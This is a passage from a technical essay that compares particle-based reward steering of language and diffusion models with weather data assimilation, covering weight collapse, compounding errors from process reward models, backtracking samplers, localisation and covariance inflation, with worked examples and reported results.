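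The running example has a quadratic reward, so its scores are not Gaussian, but the same ratio applies. The effective fraction is 1 in 2.8 at the best strength (λ = 0.39), 1 in 17 at λ = 1 and 1 in 490 at λ = 4. Adding particles is hard when each is a large model's unfinished output. *Interacting particle guidance for sampling reward-tilted generative priors* (2026) identifies GPU memory as the limit on population size.

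Collapse does limit how far the reward can shift the samples, at least when the sampler scores its outputs only once. A collapsed population then behaves like best-of-N and falls short of its target. At τ = 3, the tilted distribution has an average score three standard deviations above the base model's, while the best of 100 draws averages only 2.5 above.

### Overconfident scores early in a solution

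Early in a long mathematical solution, a process reward model should give similar scores to most attempts, because it is hard to tell from their openings which will succeed. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* examines what happens when the scores differ too much. Giannone, Xu and colleagues took 1,000-token openings of solutions to 128 competition problems and used sampling to estimate how often each would lead to a correct answer. The process reward model's scores were consistently higher than these estimates.

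Scoring every opening too high by the same amount would be harmless, because only differences between scores can cause collapse. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong school students, the variance of the weights rose quickly in the first 50 steps as a few particles gained most of the weight. Runs with a higher effective sample size also solved more problems, although hard problems might lower both the effective sample size and the success rate.

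Their remedy, Entropic Particle Filtering, divides the scores by a temperature before resampling. At step t of T,

temperature = (N/ESS) × (1 − t/T), weight ∝ exp(score/temperature),

where ESS is the effective sample size under the original weights. Suppose four particles have weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, so the effective sample size is 1.08. A tenth of the way through, the temperature is 3.3, and the weights become 0.55, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.14. The effective sample size rises to 2.7, and the three trailing attempts have a reasonable chance of surviving.

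The method acts only in the first half of the steps, and only when the effective sample size is at most half the population. Under those conditions, the temperature never drops below 1. Outside them, the formula would sharpen the weights, because the temperature goes to zero at the last step. Giannone and colleagues instead describe it as settling at 1.

Look-ahead modulation, an optional addition, generates one further step from each particle, scores it, and multiplies the particle's weight by that score. The sampler then resamples and discards the extra steps. This takes one more model call per particle, but on AIME 2024 it needed only a quarter to half as many particles to match the plain version.

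Giannone and colleagues tested four language models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, using populations of 2 to 32 particles. They used one 7-billion-parameter process reward model to guide all four and to choose the final answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on four sets of increasing difficulty.

| Model and problem set | Single sample | Best-of-N | Particle filter | Entropic version |
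|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 67.2 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 45.3 | 57.8 | 60.2 | 66.4 |
| 1.5B, DeepMath | 10.2 | 20.3 | 22.7 | 25.0 |
| 1.5B, OmniMath | 5.5 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 93.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 60.9 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 7B, DeepMath | 23.4 | 32.0 | 34.4 | 35.9 |
| 7B, OmniMath | 8.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 10.9 |

These differences are small. Giannone and colleagues used random subsets of 128 problems, so each problem counts for 0.78 points. The 7B model's gains over the ordinary particle filter are one or two problems on each of the three harder sets, and the largest gain, on MATH500 with the 1.5B model, is eight problems. Scores on two independent samples of this size would differ by about 6 points by chance alone, though testing both methods on the same problems reduces that noise.

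The AIME results are averages over five runs and all population sizes. For the 7B model, the entropic version raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 19.8 to 25.1 percent, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 21.6 to 21.0 percent. The entropic version's advantage seems to depend on having room for longer answers. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, a 1.7B model solved 38.9 percent of AIME 2025 with the entropic version and 26.6 percent with the ordinary filter. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the ordinary filter did slightly better, solving 20.0 percent compared with 18.9. The ordinary filter also tended to settle on shorter answers.

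Giannone and colleagues write that the entropic version's advantage is greatest for small populations, but their AIME comparison of the 1.5B and 7B models suggests the opposite. On both years' problems, the gain is larger when the average favours large populations. On AIME 2024, the entropic version does worse than the ordinary filter when the average favours small ones. Flattening the weights keeps more attempts in the population, but the same reward model still selects the final answer. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that the method can soften overconfident scores but cannot correct a reward model that is consistently wrong.

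### Better proposals

Another way to prevent collapse is to generate better candidates, so that the weights have less to correct. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, did this for a language model that starts from fully masked text and fills in words over 50 steps. At each step:

1. Each of the N particles proposes M possible next states.
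2. The sampler estimates each candidate's prospects by predicting K finished texts from it and averaging exp(λ × reward).
3. It divides this estimate by the parent's own estimate, which gives the candidate's weight.
4. It keeps one candidate per particle, chosen at random in proportion to these weights, and gives the particle the average of the M weights.

Averaging over M candidates makes the particle's weight less noisy than using a single draw. A "fully adapted" version evaluates the candidates before choosing which parents to copy, so a promising parent can have several different children. Ordinary resampling would first make identical copies of that parent.

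The test reward was a classifier's log-probability that the text was toxic. The base model rarely produces toxic text. At λ = 10, a one-unit difference in reward multiplies a weight by 22,000. The results below give the share of toxic outputs with four particles, eight candidates per particle and four predicted texts per candidate.

| Method | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% |
| Best-of-N | 2.2% |
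| Ordinary particle filter | 25% |
| Nested | 39% |
| Nested, fully adapted | 40% |

Doubling the population to eight particles raised the ordinary filter to 57 percent, a bigger gain than nesting gave. The nested methods reached about 70 percent with eight particles and improved little beyond 8 to 16 candidates per particle. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues gave the methods equal numbers of calls to the diffusion model but did not count the extra calls to the reward model, which they consider to take less compute.

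Weather filters gain less from better proposals. Slivinski and Snyder report that the required ensemble size grows exponentially even with the optimal proposal, which uses the current observation to move each particle. Suppose each variable has variance 1 before the forecast, the model's noise adds 1, and the instrument's error variance is 1. By their formulas, each variable adds 8 to τ² in an ordinary filter and 0.875 with the optimal proposal, so the optimal proposal lets the filter handle about nine times as many variables before it collapses.

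A steered model has an advantage here because the sampler can preview the finished output, whereas a forecaster has no readings from tomorrow. With perfect previews, every particle would have the same weight and the population would not collapse. Real previews rest on a few predicted texts, and if their scaled rewards vary widely, one text dominates the average, so the difficulty moves into computing the preview.

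### Localisation

Ensemble Kalman filters with 50 to a few hundred members work on weather models with hundreds of millions of variables. Yet if we treat the members as particles and calculate their weights, the weights collapse. *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us* (Morzfeld, Hodyss and Snyder, 2015) examines how the filter can succeed despite this collapse.

Forecasters address this partly through localisation, which lets each observation update only nearby variables. In a 50-member ensemble, two unrelated variables typically show a correlation of about 0.14 by chance. They therefore multiply the sample covariance between two places by a factor that shrinks with distance, so that a thermometer in Lisbon does not alter the analysis over Tokyo.

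The rest of the answer is that forecasters judge a filter by its average error per variable, while a particle's weight multiplies small discrepancies over every variable. Suppose a 50-member ensemble has the right mean apart from sampling noise, but a variance 10 percent too large in every direction. The formulas of Morzfeld and colleagues put its average squared error only about 2 percent above the ideal, however many variables there are. But correcting the ensemble with weights would divide its effective sample size by 8 for 500 independent variables and by a billion for 5,000.

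A particle filter can localise as well, by giving each grid point its own weights based only on nearby observations. In the 200-variable example, a typical reading then leaves about 60 percent of the particles effective for the variable it measures, however many variables there are. *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?* (2013) argues for such filters on the grounds that correlations decay with distance. Ignoring distant observations introduces a bias. Morzfeld and colleagues infer that this bias is probably small in meteorology because localised Kalman filters work well there, but they do not prove that local particle filters would too.

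Neighbouring regions must also fit together, but they may select different particles. If one particle has a storm front over Ireland and another has it over Wales, the combined map could show two fronts or none. *Localization in High-Dimensional Monte Carlo Filtering* (Robert and Künsch, 2016) warns that localising a particle filter blindly creates harmful discontinuities of this kind, although localisation works well for the ensemble Kalman filter. *Particle filters for high-dimensional geoscience applications* says that smoothing the boundaries between regions may blur real fronts and upset the physical balance between variables.

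### What counts as nearby in a text or an image?

Localisation works only if distant parts of the output are nearly independent and the reward is a sum of local scores. If a text has ten paragraphs with independent scaled scores, each with standard deviation 1, scoring whole texts gives τ² = 10 and an effective fraction of 1 in 22,000. Choosing each paragraph separately gives an effective fraction of 1 in 2.7 for each paragraph.

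Some rewards split like this, such as a count of insults per sentence or the brightness of one corner of an image, but a single preference score for a whole essay does not. Distant parts of a base model's output also depend on each other more than distant parts of the atmosphere do. The last line of a proof may depend on a definition in the first, and both eyes in a portrait should look in the same direction even if they are many pixels apart. An essay assembled from the ten best-scoring paragraphs of different drafts could contradict itself, just as the combined weather map could show two fronts.

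Particle methods for text already divide the problem along the length of the text, rather than by region as local weather filters do. They score and resample as the text grows, so each round handles only the variation added since the last one. Each new passage continues one surviving draft, which avoids the mismatches that local weather filters can create where regions meet. However, the sampler has to score unfinished text, and process reward models tend to get those scores wrong early in the text.

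### A healthy effective sample size

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it does not measure whether the particles differ from one another. With the weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, drawing four survivors independently produces four copies of the leading particle 85 percent of the time. Standard resampling then sets all weights equal, as *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) describes, and the effective sample size rises from 1.08 to its maximum of 4. Fearnhead and Künsch (2017), in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, point out that copies become different again only if the model adds enough randomness as it runs forward. Copies of a text can diverge after resampling, but they will always share the same opening.

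Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, conclude that the standard formula rests on so many assumptions that it is hard to defend even as an approximation. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) proposes a diagnostic that also accounts for similarity, though it compares the distributions the samples are drawn from rather than the samples.

Even a perfect measure of diversity would not show whether the reward is wrong. In the running example, users want x = 1. With λ = 1, a correct reward that peaks at 1 and a wrong one that peaks at −1 both give an effective fraction of 73 percent, because the base model is symmetric about zero. But the expected squared distance from x = 1 falls from 2 to 0.75 with the correct reward and rises to 2.75 with the wrong one. A low effective fraction does not show that the reward is wrong either, because a reward that peaks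 at 4 leaves 6 percent of the particles effective whether or not users want x = 4.

The toxicity experiment also shows that better sampling does not always improve results by an independent measure. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues checked the outputs with a second classifier not used for steering. With four particles and four predicted texts per candidate, nesting raised the share of toxic outputs according to both classifiers. With eight particles, 16 predicted texts and eight candidates each, nesting raised the share from 67 to 74 percent according to the classifier that supplied the reward, but the share stayed at 59 percent according to the second classifier.

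## What happens when the same flawed score is applied at every step?

Particle methods score a text many times as it grows, and a weather centre corrects its forecast every few hours. When every correction uses the same reward model or the same instruments, errors can build up in two ways. A sampler may treat repeated scores as independent evidence and so count one error many times. Even without double counting, each slightly wrong score can bias a choice a little, and these biases add up over a long text.

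### One error counted many times

Suppose 100 scores of the same quantity each have error variance s², and any two of the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors were independent, the average score would have variance 0.01s². The true variance is

s² × (1/100 + 99/100 × 0.5) = 0.505s²,

about fifty times larger. The shared part of the error does not average out, so the 100 scores are worth about two independent ones. If the errors are identical, 100 scores are worth one.

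In an update, this mistake makes the forecaster overconfident. For example, suppose a forecast has variance 1 and 100 readings each have error variance 1, with the same correlation of 0.5 between their errors. A forecaster who assumes the errors are independent uses a gain of 0.99 and computes an analysis variance of 0.01, but the expected squared error is 0.50. The correct gain of 0.66 would lower it to 0.34. The understated variance also carries into the next cycle, where it can contribute to filter divergence.

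### How weather centres handle shared errors

*On the impact of observation error correlations in data assimilation* (Goux, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that infrared soundings, radar winds and satellite measurements of sea level all have significant error correlations. The simplest remedy is thinning, which means discarding most of a dense data set so that the remaining readings are far enough apart to have nearly independent errors. If neighbouring readings have an error correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further reading, keeping every twentieth reading lowers the correlation between neighbours to 0.12 but discards 95 percent of the data.

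Alternatively, the centre can keep the data and assume a larger error variance. Suppose two neighbouring readings each have error variance 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their average has an error variance of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for independent errors. Their difference has an error variance of 1 instead of 2, because the shared part of the error cancels. If the centre still treats the errors as independent but raises the assumed variance of each reading to 1.5, it gets the correct 0.75 for the average but 3 for the difference. It no longer gives the average too much weight, but it underuses accurate information about how the quantity changes from one place to the next.

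Goux and colleagues studied this trade-off in theory and with simulated sea-level readings in a global ocean model. A larger assumed variance removes most of the harm when observation errors are correlated over much shorter distances than forecast errors, but it cannot replace modelling the correlations when observation errors are correlated over longer distances.

Several weather centres already model the error correlations between channels of a single satellite instrument, and their forecasts have improved. Error correlations between places are harder to model because the readings do not split into small independent groups. Goux and colleagues represent them with a diffusion process on a mesh that connects the observation points. Another method adds the differences between neighbouring readings as extra observations, which in one case made the data set almost five times larger. A poorly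 built correlation model can also make the analysis hard to compute, so forecasters may adjust the error matrix first. *The impact of using reconditioned correlated observation error covariance matrices* (2019) tests this adjustment at the Met Office.

Each remedy has a counterpart in steering. A sampler can score only every tenth step, or divide the reward strength by the number of times it applies the reward. It can also weight particles by the differences between successive scores, which removes the double counting completely.

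### Whole scores and score differences

In forecasting, each batch of readings is new evidence, so multiplying the likelihoods is correct if the errors are independent. A steered output has only one reward, which the sampler receives when the output is finished. Earlier scores are estimates of that reward, so multiplying them counts the same evidence repeatedly.

The ideal score for an unfinished output is the average of exp(λ × reward) over all its possible completions, which researchers call its value. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard particle update as the previous weight times the process reward model's score. If the score after each step t is an estimate V_t of the value, a particle's total weight after T steps is V₁ × V₂ × … × V_T, even if the sampler resamples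 along the way.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, and Zhu and Lu multiply by the ratio of successive values instead:

(V₁/V₀) × (V₂/V₁) × … × (V_T/V_{T−1}) = V_T/V₀.

All the intermediate values in the product cancel. V₀ is the same for every particle, so the product differs between particles only through the final score. On a logarithmic scale these ratios are score differences, like the change in estimated reward that Feynman–Kac steering can use.

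The running example shows the problem with multiplying whole scores. Suppose the base model builds x from equal, independent steps with a total variance of 1, and the sampler has access to the exact value after each step.

| Weighting | Mean | Variance | Expected squared distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios, any number of steps | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Whole scores, 2 steps | 2.40 | 0.47 | 2.43 |
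| Whole scores, 10 steps | 3.55 | 0.28 | 6.81 |

With only two steps, applying the whole score at each step already leaves the outputs farther from what users want than not steering at all, even though every intermediate value is exact.

Multiplying the scores is correct if each one is the probability that the newest step is right given that the earlier ones are, because the product is then the probability that the whole solution is right. But if each score estimates the whole solution's chance of success, multiplying gives a draft that scores 0.6 at each of 50 steps about 9,100 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 at each step, when it should get only 1.2 times the weight.

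### Small errors over a long text

A sampler can also use intermediate values while generating a single text, without a population. It chooses each token with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the estimated value of the text with that token added. If the values are exact, this produces the tilted distribution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how the method fails when the values are slightly wrong.

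In their first example, the base model writes strings of H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability, and the reward accepts only strings without c. The target distribution therefore chooses a or b with equal probability at every position. The true value of an unfinished string without c is 2/3 raised to the number of letters still to come. If the estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, the sampler picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 0.524 for ε = 0.1.

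This bias shifts the average number of a's by about εH/4, while chance variation in that number is about √H/2, so the ratio of the shift to the chance variation grows in proportion to ε√H. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is at least of order ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. When no value is wrong by more than 10 percent (ε = 0.1), the distance is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

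The second example uses accurate values that arrive one step late. The base model writes H random bits, and the target weights each string by the exponential of its number of ones, so each bit should be 1 with probability 0.73. The delayed value of a string doesn't depend on its latest bit. Both choices for the next bit therefore get the same value, and the sampler reproduces the base model, with half ones and half zeros. The KL divergence from the target is 0.12 per bit, or 12 for a string of 100 bits.

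Neither failure occurs if the values are consistent, meaning that the value of each unfinished text equals the base model's average of the values one token later. At each step the sampler divides by that average to make the probabilities sum to one. With consistent values, this means dividing by the previous value, so the intermediate values again cancel and a text's probability is its base probability times V_T/V₀.

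The values in the three-letter example are inconsistent because they don't equal the average of the values one letter later. With ε = 0.1, two letters before the end, the estimated value is 0.49 for a string ending in a and 0.44 for one ending in b, but the values one letter later average 0.47 for both. Training a network to predict final rewards does not guarantee consistency. Values computed from the token probabilities of a second trained model are consistent by construction, and Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why they have guided token choices better in practice. Consistent values can still be wrong, but the resulting error does not grow with the length of the text.

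Zhu and Lu's condition, that the inconsistency per step be at most of order 1/T, fits this account. If each of T steps is off by a factor of at most 1 + 1/T, the combined error is a factor of less than 2.72, however long the text is.

### A sampler that can delete tokens

In the delayed example, each score shows whether the previous bit was a good choice, but a left-to-right sampler can no longer change that bit. VGB, the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can delete it. VGB is a random walk over finished and unfinished texts. At each step it stays where it is with probability one half, and otherwise chooses between these moves:

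- adding a token, with weight equal to the token's base probability times the estimated value of the extended text;
- deleting the last token, with weight equal to the estimated value of the current text.

The walk therefore adds an overrated token too often and also deletes it too often. In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, 51 percent of the walk's moves in the middle of a string are deletions when the text ends in "a", compared with 49 percent when it ends in "b".

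These errors cancel exactly for finished texts. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of producing a text y, finished or not, and V(y) the text's estimated value. Suppose the walk visits each text with frequency proportional to p(y) times the total weight of the moves available there. The flow from an unfinished text to its extension y is then proportional to p(y)V(y), and so is the flow back. Since every pair of opposite flows balances, the frequencies stay constant. The only move from a finished text is deletion, which has weight V(y), so the walk visits finished texts in proportion to p(y)V(y). If V(y) is the exact exponential of the scaled reward for finished texts, this is the tilted distribution, whatever values the unfinished texts have.

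The intermediate values still determine how long the walk takes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and the final score is exact, the finished texts come within total variation distance δ of the target after about H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) steps, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished text, so users may need to rerun it about H times. A modified walk reduces the total time from order H³ to order H².

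A second guarantee requires the values to be accurate only on average over the target's outputs, and allows errors in the final score. It takes on the order of H⁵ steps, and its conclusion is weaker. For all but a fraction δ of the target's outputs, VGB generates each text with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its target probability. VGB can therefore still produce good texts, though it may produce them in the wrong proportions, and best-of-N can pick them out if an exact reward is available for that last choice.

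### What the VGB experiments found

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a network to estimate values in the three-letter task. VGB came closer to the target than token-by-token sampling, and its advantage grew with the length of the string. They then trained a small language model on sequences of brackets, 80 percent square and 20 percent round, and had it continue an unusual opening of 16 round brackets. They compared VGB with two methods that choose among candidate blocks of tokens, and no setting of either beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity.

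When a model with half a billion parameters wrote Python test cases, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92 to 70 on the paper's measure. It made no clear difference to the types of object in the tests or the share of distinct outputs. In another experiment, the model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The value estimate was only a check for the letter, multiplied by a constant for each remaining token. A language model judging coherence preferred VGB's sentences across a broad range of constants.

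These tests are better evidence that backtracking works in practice than that the exact guarantee holds. To save time, the researchers stopped each walk at the first finished text, which can bias the results. In most tests, VGB also needed more computation than the simpler sampler.

### Correcting the same errors with particles

A particle population weighted by value ratios also tolerates intermediate errors, but it may need many particles. Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most

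√(C/N) × (H + the sum over intermediate steps of √χ²),

where N is the number of particles and C limits how much one step can raise the true value. For each step, χ² measures how far the estimated values distort the distribution of unfinished texts. With exact values, C = 2 and H = 100, the formula requires two million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the corresponding lower bound grows only as √H.

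Even with exact values, an ordinary particle filter needs more particles for longer texts, because normalising the weights makes each particle's survival depend on the others. Golowich and colleagues remove this dependence by accepting or rejecting each extension separately, so a fixed number of particles is enough when the values are nearly exact. They prove that, with imperfect values, any particle method that prunes without looking ahead needs a number of particles that grows with the length of the text, if only slowly. Particle methods are faster than VGB because a computer can extend the particles in parallel over H rounds, while VGB takes about H² sequential steps.

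They also tested how well the theory predicts results on competition mathematics. With 32 particles, the filter matched or beat best-of-N on most problems. But when they varied how sharply the process reward model separated good openings from bad ones, the filter often solved more problems at settings with a larger χ². A user who needs only one correct proof doesn't need the filter to sample all correct proofs at their proper frequencies.

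### Going back in images and in weather

Instead of deleting tokens, a diffusion sampler can add noise to a partly finished image and denoise it again. Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, use this procedure to build a version of VGB for diffusion models. The finished samples converge to the tilted distribution even when the intermediate scores are wrong, provided the final reward is exact and the noising and denoising steps are exact reverses of each other. If the steps do not match, the sampler needs a correction, and omitting it can shift the final distribution.

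In experiments with images, Jeon and Tao's search continued to raise the reward after methods that only denoise had levelled off. This shows that it searches better, but an image with a higher reward is not necessarily better. Jain and colleagues' *Diffusion Tree Sampling* revisits early steps differently, by keeping a tree of partly denoised states and using the reward of each finished sample to update the value estimates of all the states that led to it. It then uses these improved estimates to choose the early steps of later samples.

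The closest weather method is smoothing, which uses later observations to revise the estimate of an earlier state. 4D-Var does this within each 12-hour window. If the base model in the running example builds x in two equal steps, smoothing with the final reward moves the mean of the halfway point from 0 to 1.

Smoothing would help with delayed scores, as backtracking does, because both apply later information to earlier choices. But a smoother revises its estimate of past weather, while VGB revises a text before anyone receives it. Smoothing also lacks VGB's protection against wrong intermediate scores, because every observation in the window contributes to the smoothed estimate, and a biased one shifts the result whether it comes early or late. VGB can cancel errors in its intermediate scores only because it treats the final score as exact.

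VGB therefore does not correct an error in the final reward. In the running example, a perfect version of the algorithm would still sample from N(2, 0.5), even though users want 1.

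## Does covariance inflation help when the reward is wrong?

When an ensemble has too little spread, forecasters usually apply covariance inflation, which makes the next update follow the observations more closely. In steering, the reward takes the place of the observations, so inflating the base model's covariance makes the outputs follow the reward more closely, which does harm if the reward is wrong.

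### How inflation limits the lag

In the earlier example of a drifting truth, the filter's gain keeps shrinking, so its estimate falls further behind the truth with every reading, even though the readings are perfect.

If we multiply the forecast variance by 1.25 before each update, the gain K settles at 0.2, because the update multiplies the variance by 1 − K and the variance stops changing when 1.25 × (1 − K) = 1. At each step the truth moves ahead by d, and the update then closes a fifth of the gap. The lag e after the update settles where e = 0.8(e + d), so e = 4d. With d = 0.1 and R = 1, the lag is 0.4 and the computed standard deviation is 0.45. Without inflation, they are 5.0 and 0.10 after 100 readings.

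For any inflation factor c, the gain K settles at 1 − 1/c and the lag at d/(c − 1). A larger factor shortens the lag but lets more instrument noise into the estimate. If the readings have independent errors of variance 1, the noise adds K/(2 − K) to the expected squared error.

| Inflation factor | Gain | Squared lag | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
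| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Inflation gives the readings enough weight to correct the forecast. It does not improve the forecasting model, which still predicts no change at every step.

### The forms of inflation

| Form | Change | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | P becomes cP | Sampling error in a small ensemble |
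| Additive | Each member receives random noise with mean zero and variance Q, so P becomes P + Q | Errors in the forecasting model |
| Relaxation to prior perturbations | Each member's deviation from the mean becomes (1 − α) × its deviation after the update + α × its deviation before | Too large a loss of spread in the update |
| Relaxation to prior spread | The standard deviation becomes (1 − α) × its value after the update + α × its value before | The same |
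| Adaptive | c or Q changes at every cycle, depending on the gap between forecasts and readings | Errors that vary with time and place |

In the drifting example, multiplicative and additive inflation can have the same effect. The variance after each update is 0.2, and multiplying it by 1.25 or adding 0.05 gives 0.25. If the instrument then fails, the variance after 20 cycles without a reading is 17 with multiplicative inflation but only 1.2 with additive inflation. A constant factor can therefore produce far too much spread where observations are few.

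Relaxation avoids this problem because it restores only spread that an update has removed. Whitaker and Hamill proposed relaxation to prior spread in a 2011 workshop paper, *Evaluating methods for representing model error using ensemble data assimilation*, followed by a journal version, *Evaluating Methods to Account for System Errors in Ensemble Data Assimilation* (2012). With α = 0.3, the new standard deviation is 70 percent of the value after the update plus 30 percent of the value before it. In the running example, it would rise from 0.71 to 0.79.

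The older method, relaxation to prior perturbations, mixes the members' deviations themselves. In Whitaker and Hamill's experiments, ensemble spread grew by 19 percent between updates with this method, compared with 7.6 percent with relaxation to prior spread. If α is too large, however, the members line up along the few fastest-growing directions, and the errors become very large.

DART's *Inflation*, a guide to data assimilation software, recommends starting without inflation and then trying an adaptive inflation factor before the update. It suggests inflating before the update to address model errors and after it to address sampling errors. *Comparing adaptive prior and posterior inflation for ensemble filters* proposes an adaptive scheme for inflating after the update. DART's inflation factors usually lie between 1 and 30, and much larger values generally indicate a problem with the assimilation.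 Every version of inflation in DART moves ensemble members away from or towards their average without changing that average.

### What the weather experiments found

Whitaker and Hamill simulated the true weather with a simplified global model and gave the filter a coarser version of that model. The filter had 20 members and received readings from 1,022 places every 12 hours. Of the four inflation methods used alone, additive noise was the most accurate, followed by relaxation to prior spread, relaxation to prior perturbations and a constant factor. Combining additive noise with relaxation to prior spread gave the lowest error, 8.6 metres per second.

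Two further tests separated the effects of sampling error and model error. When the filter used the same model as the simulated truth, leaving only sampling error, multiplicative inflation alone beat every combination. When the filter had 200 members instead of 20, model error dominated, and additive noise alone was best.

The noise should resemble the model's actual errors. In *Accounting for the Error Due to Unresolved Scales in Ensemble Data Assimilation*, Hamill and Whitaker got the best results with noise sampled from the differences between fine and coarse forecasts. This closed about 40 percent of the gap in accuracy between an older assimilation method and a nearly perfect system. Noise based on 24-hour changes in the weather worked less well, and noise based on departures from the model's average climate was worse still. Hamill and Whitaker suspect that both of these kinds of noise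 were correlated over too long a distance.

Scheffler, Carrassi and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical effects of inflation in ensemble-based data assimilation*, measured how much inflation a filter needs on the 40-variable Lorenz-96 model. The best constant factor was about 1.01 with a perfect model and 1.21 with random model errors. In both cases, larger factors made the analysis worse. Even with an adaptive factor, model errors doubled the analysis error from 0.008 to 0.016.

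They also found that repeated multiplication spreads the ensemble into more directions. A single multiplication leaves the directions unchanged, but over many cycles inflation amplifies small deviations that the model would otherwise damp. With the best factor, the ensemble's variance covered as many as 27 directions, although errors persist or grow in only 14. Hybrid schemes, which multiply the deviations in the main directions and add noise in the others, reduced the error slightly further.

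None of this corrects a forecast that is wrong on average. Li and colleagues (2009) point out that inflation and relaxation represent model error in the ensemble's spread, not in its mean. Whitaker and Hamill subtracted the average from their noise before adding it. Correcting the mean may not be enough either, since *Accounting for Model Errors in Ensemble Data Assimilation* reports that two methods that only removed bias did not beat inflation. Raanes and colleagues advise treating known errors, such as a bias, with more specific methods before using multiplicative inflation.

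Additive inflation can reduce bias if the noise has a non-zero average. *Accounting for Model Error in Atmospheric Forecasts* (Crawford, Frolov and colleagues, 2020) drew its noise from the corrections that past observations had made to a US Navy weather model. This improved the spread and reduced the model's bias. The method relies on the observations, which determine the corrections. In the running example, the reward supplies the correction instead, moving the mean from 0 to 2, an average correction of 2. Adding that correction to the base model would start the next round at 2, and the same reward would then move the mean to 3.

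### Inflation that prevents blow-ups

Tong and colleagues designed an adaptive scheme to prevent catastrophic divergence. It monitors two quantities. The first, Θ, is the root-mean-square gap between the members' predicted readings and the actual ones. The second, Ξ, is the size of the sample covariance between observed and unobserved variables, which drives the blow-ups. If both are below set thresholds, the scheme does nothing. Otherwise, it adds

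constant × Θ(1 + Ξ)

to the variance of every variable when it computes the gain.

They prove that the observed variables of every updated member then stay within a fixed distance of the readings that member receives. If the model also dissipates energy, the whole ensemble stays bounded on average, no matter how long the filter runs.

They tested the scheme on a strongly turbulent five-variable Lorenz-96 model, with six ensemble members and precise readings of one variable. The table shows results from 100 runs of each filter.

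| Inflation | Runs that blew up | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| Constant | 18% | – |
| Adaptive | 0% | 24.5 |
| Constant and adaptive | 0% | 11.9 |

For comparison, an estimate based only on the latest reading and the model's long-run statistics has an error of 12.9. The adaptive scheme alone therefore kept the filter stable but left it nearly useless. A smaller constant term reduced the combined filter's error to 8.5, although the filter blew up in 42 percent of runs when it used constant inflation of that size alone.

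The bound on the distance from the readings holds whether or not the readings are accurate. If the readings came from a misspecified reward, the same mechanism would keep the particles near the reward's peak.

### Inflating the base model or the reward's error

The gain P/(P + R) depends only on the ratio of the two variances. Doubling P and doubling R therefore have opposite effects on the mean, even though both represent more uncertainty. The table applies each change to the running example, where the reward peaks at 4 and users want 1.

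| Change | Gain | Mean | Variance | Expected squared distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Double the forecast variance P | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 3.44 |
| Double the reward's error variance R | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Halve the forecast variance P | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Doubling P more than doubles the expected squared distance, and doubling R roughly halves it. Both changes give a variance of 0.67, so the diversity of the outputs does not distinguish them. Doubling R is the same as halving λ, which is one of several ways to weaken the reward.

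The last row shows deflation, which is an inflation factor below one. Raanes and colleagues note that deflation sometimes makes an ensemble filter more accurate. Here it keeps the mean closer to the base model's when the reward is wrong, but makes the outputs less varied.

A developer could widen a base model by sampling at a higher temperature. In the Gaussian case, doubling the variance is equivalent to raising the density to the power one half, as a temperature of 2 does. Tilting the result by the reward gives

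p(x)^(1/2) × exp(r(x)) = [p(x) × exp(2r(x))]^(1/2).

The expression in square brackets is the unnormalised tilted distribution at λ = 2. Taking the square root flattens it but doesn't move its peak, so widening the base model moves the most probable output exactly as far as doubling the reward strength would.

Covariance inflation stretches an ensemble away from its average. This has no direct equivalent for text, because sentences can't be averaged, but it is possible in ensemble Kalman guidance for images and physical fields. There, the push on each particle is proportional to the particles' sample covariance, so doubling that covariance would roughly double the push towards the measurements.

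### When the base model really is too narrow

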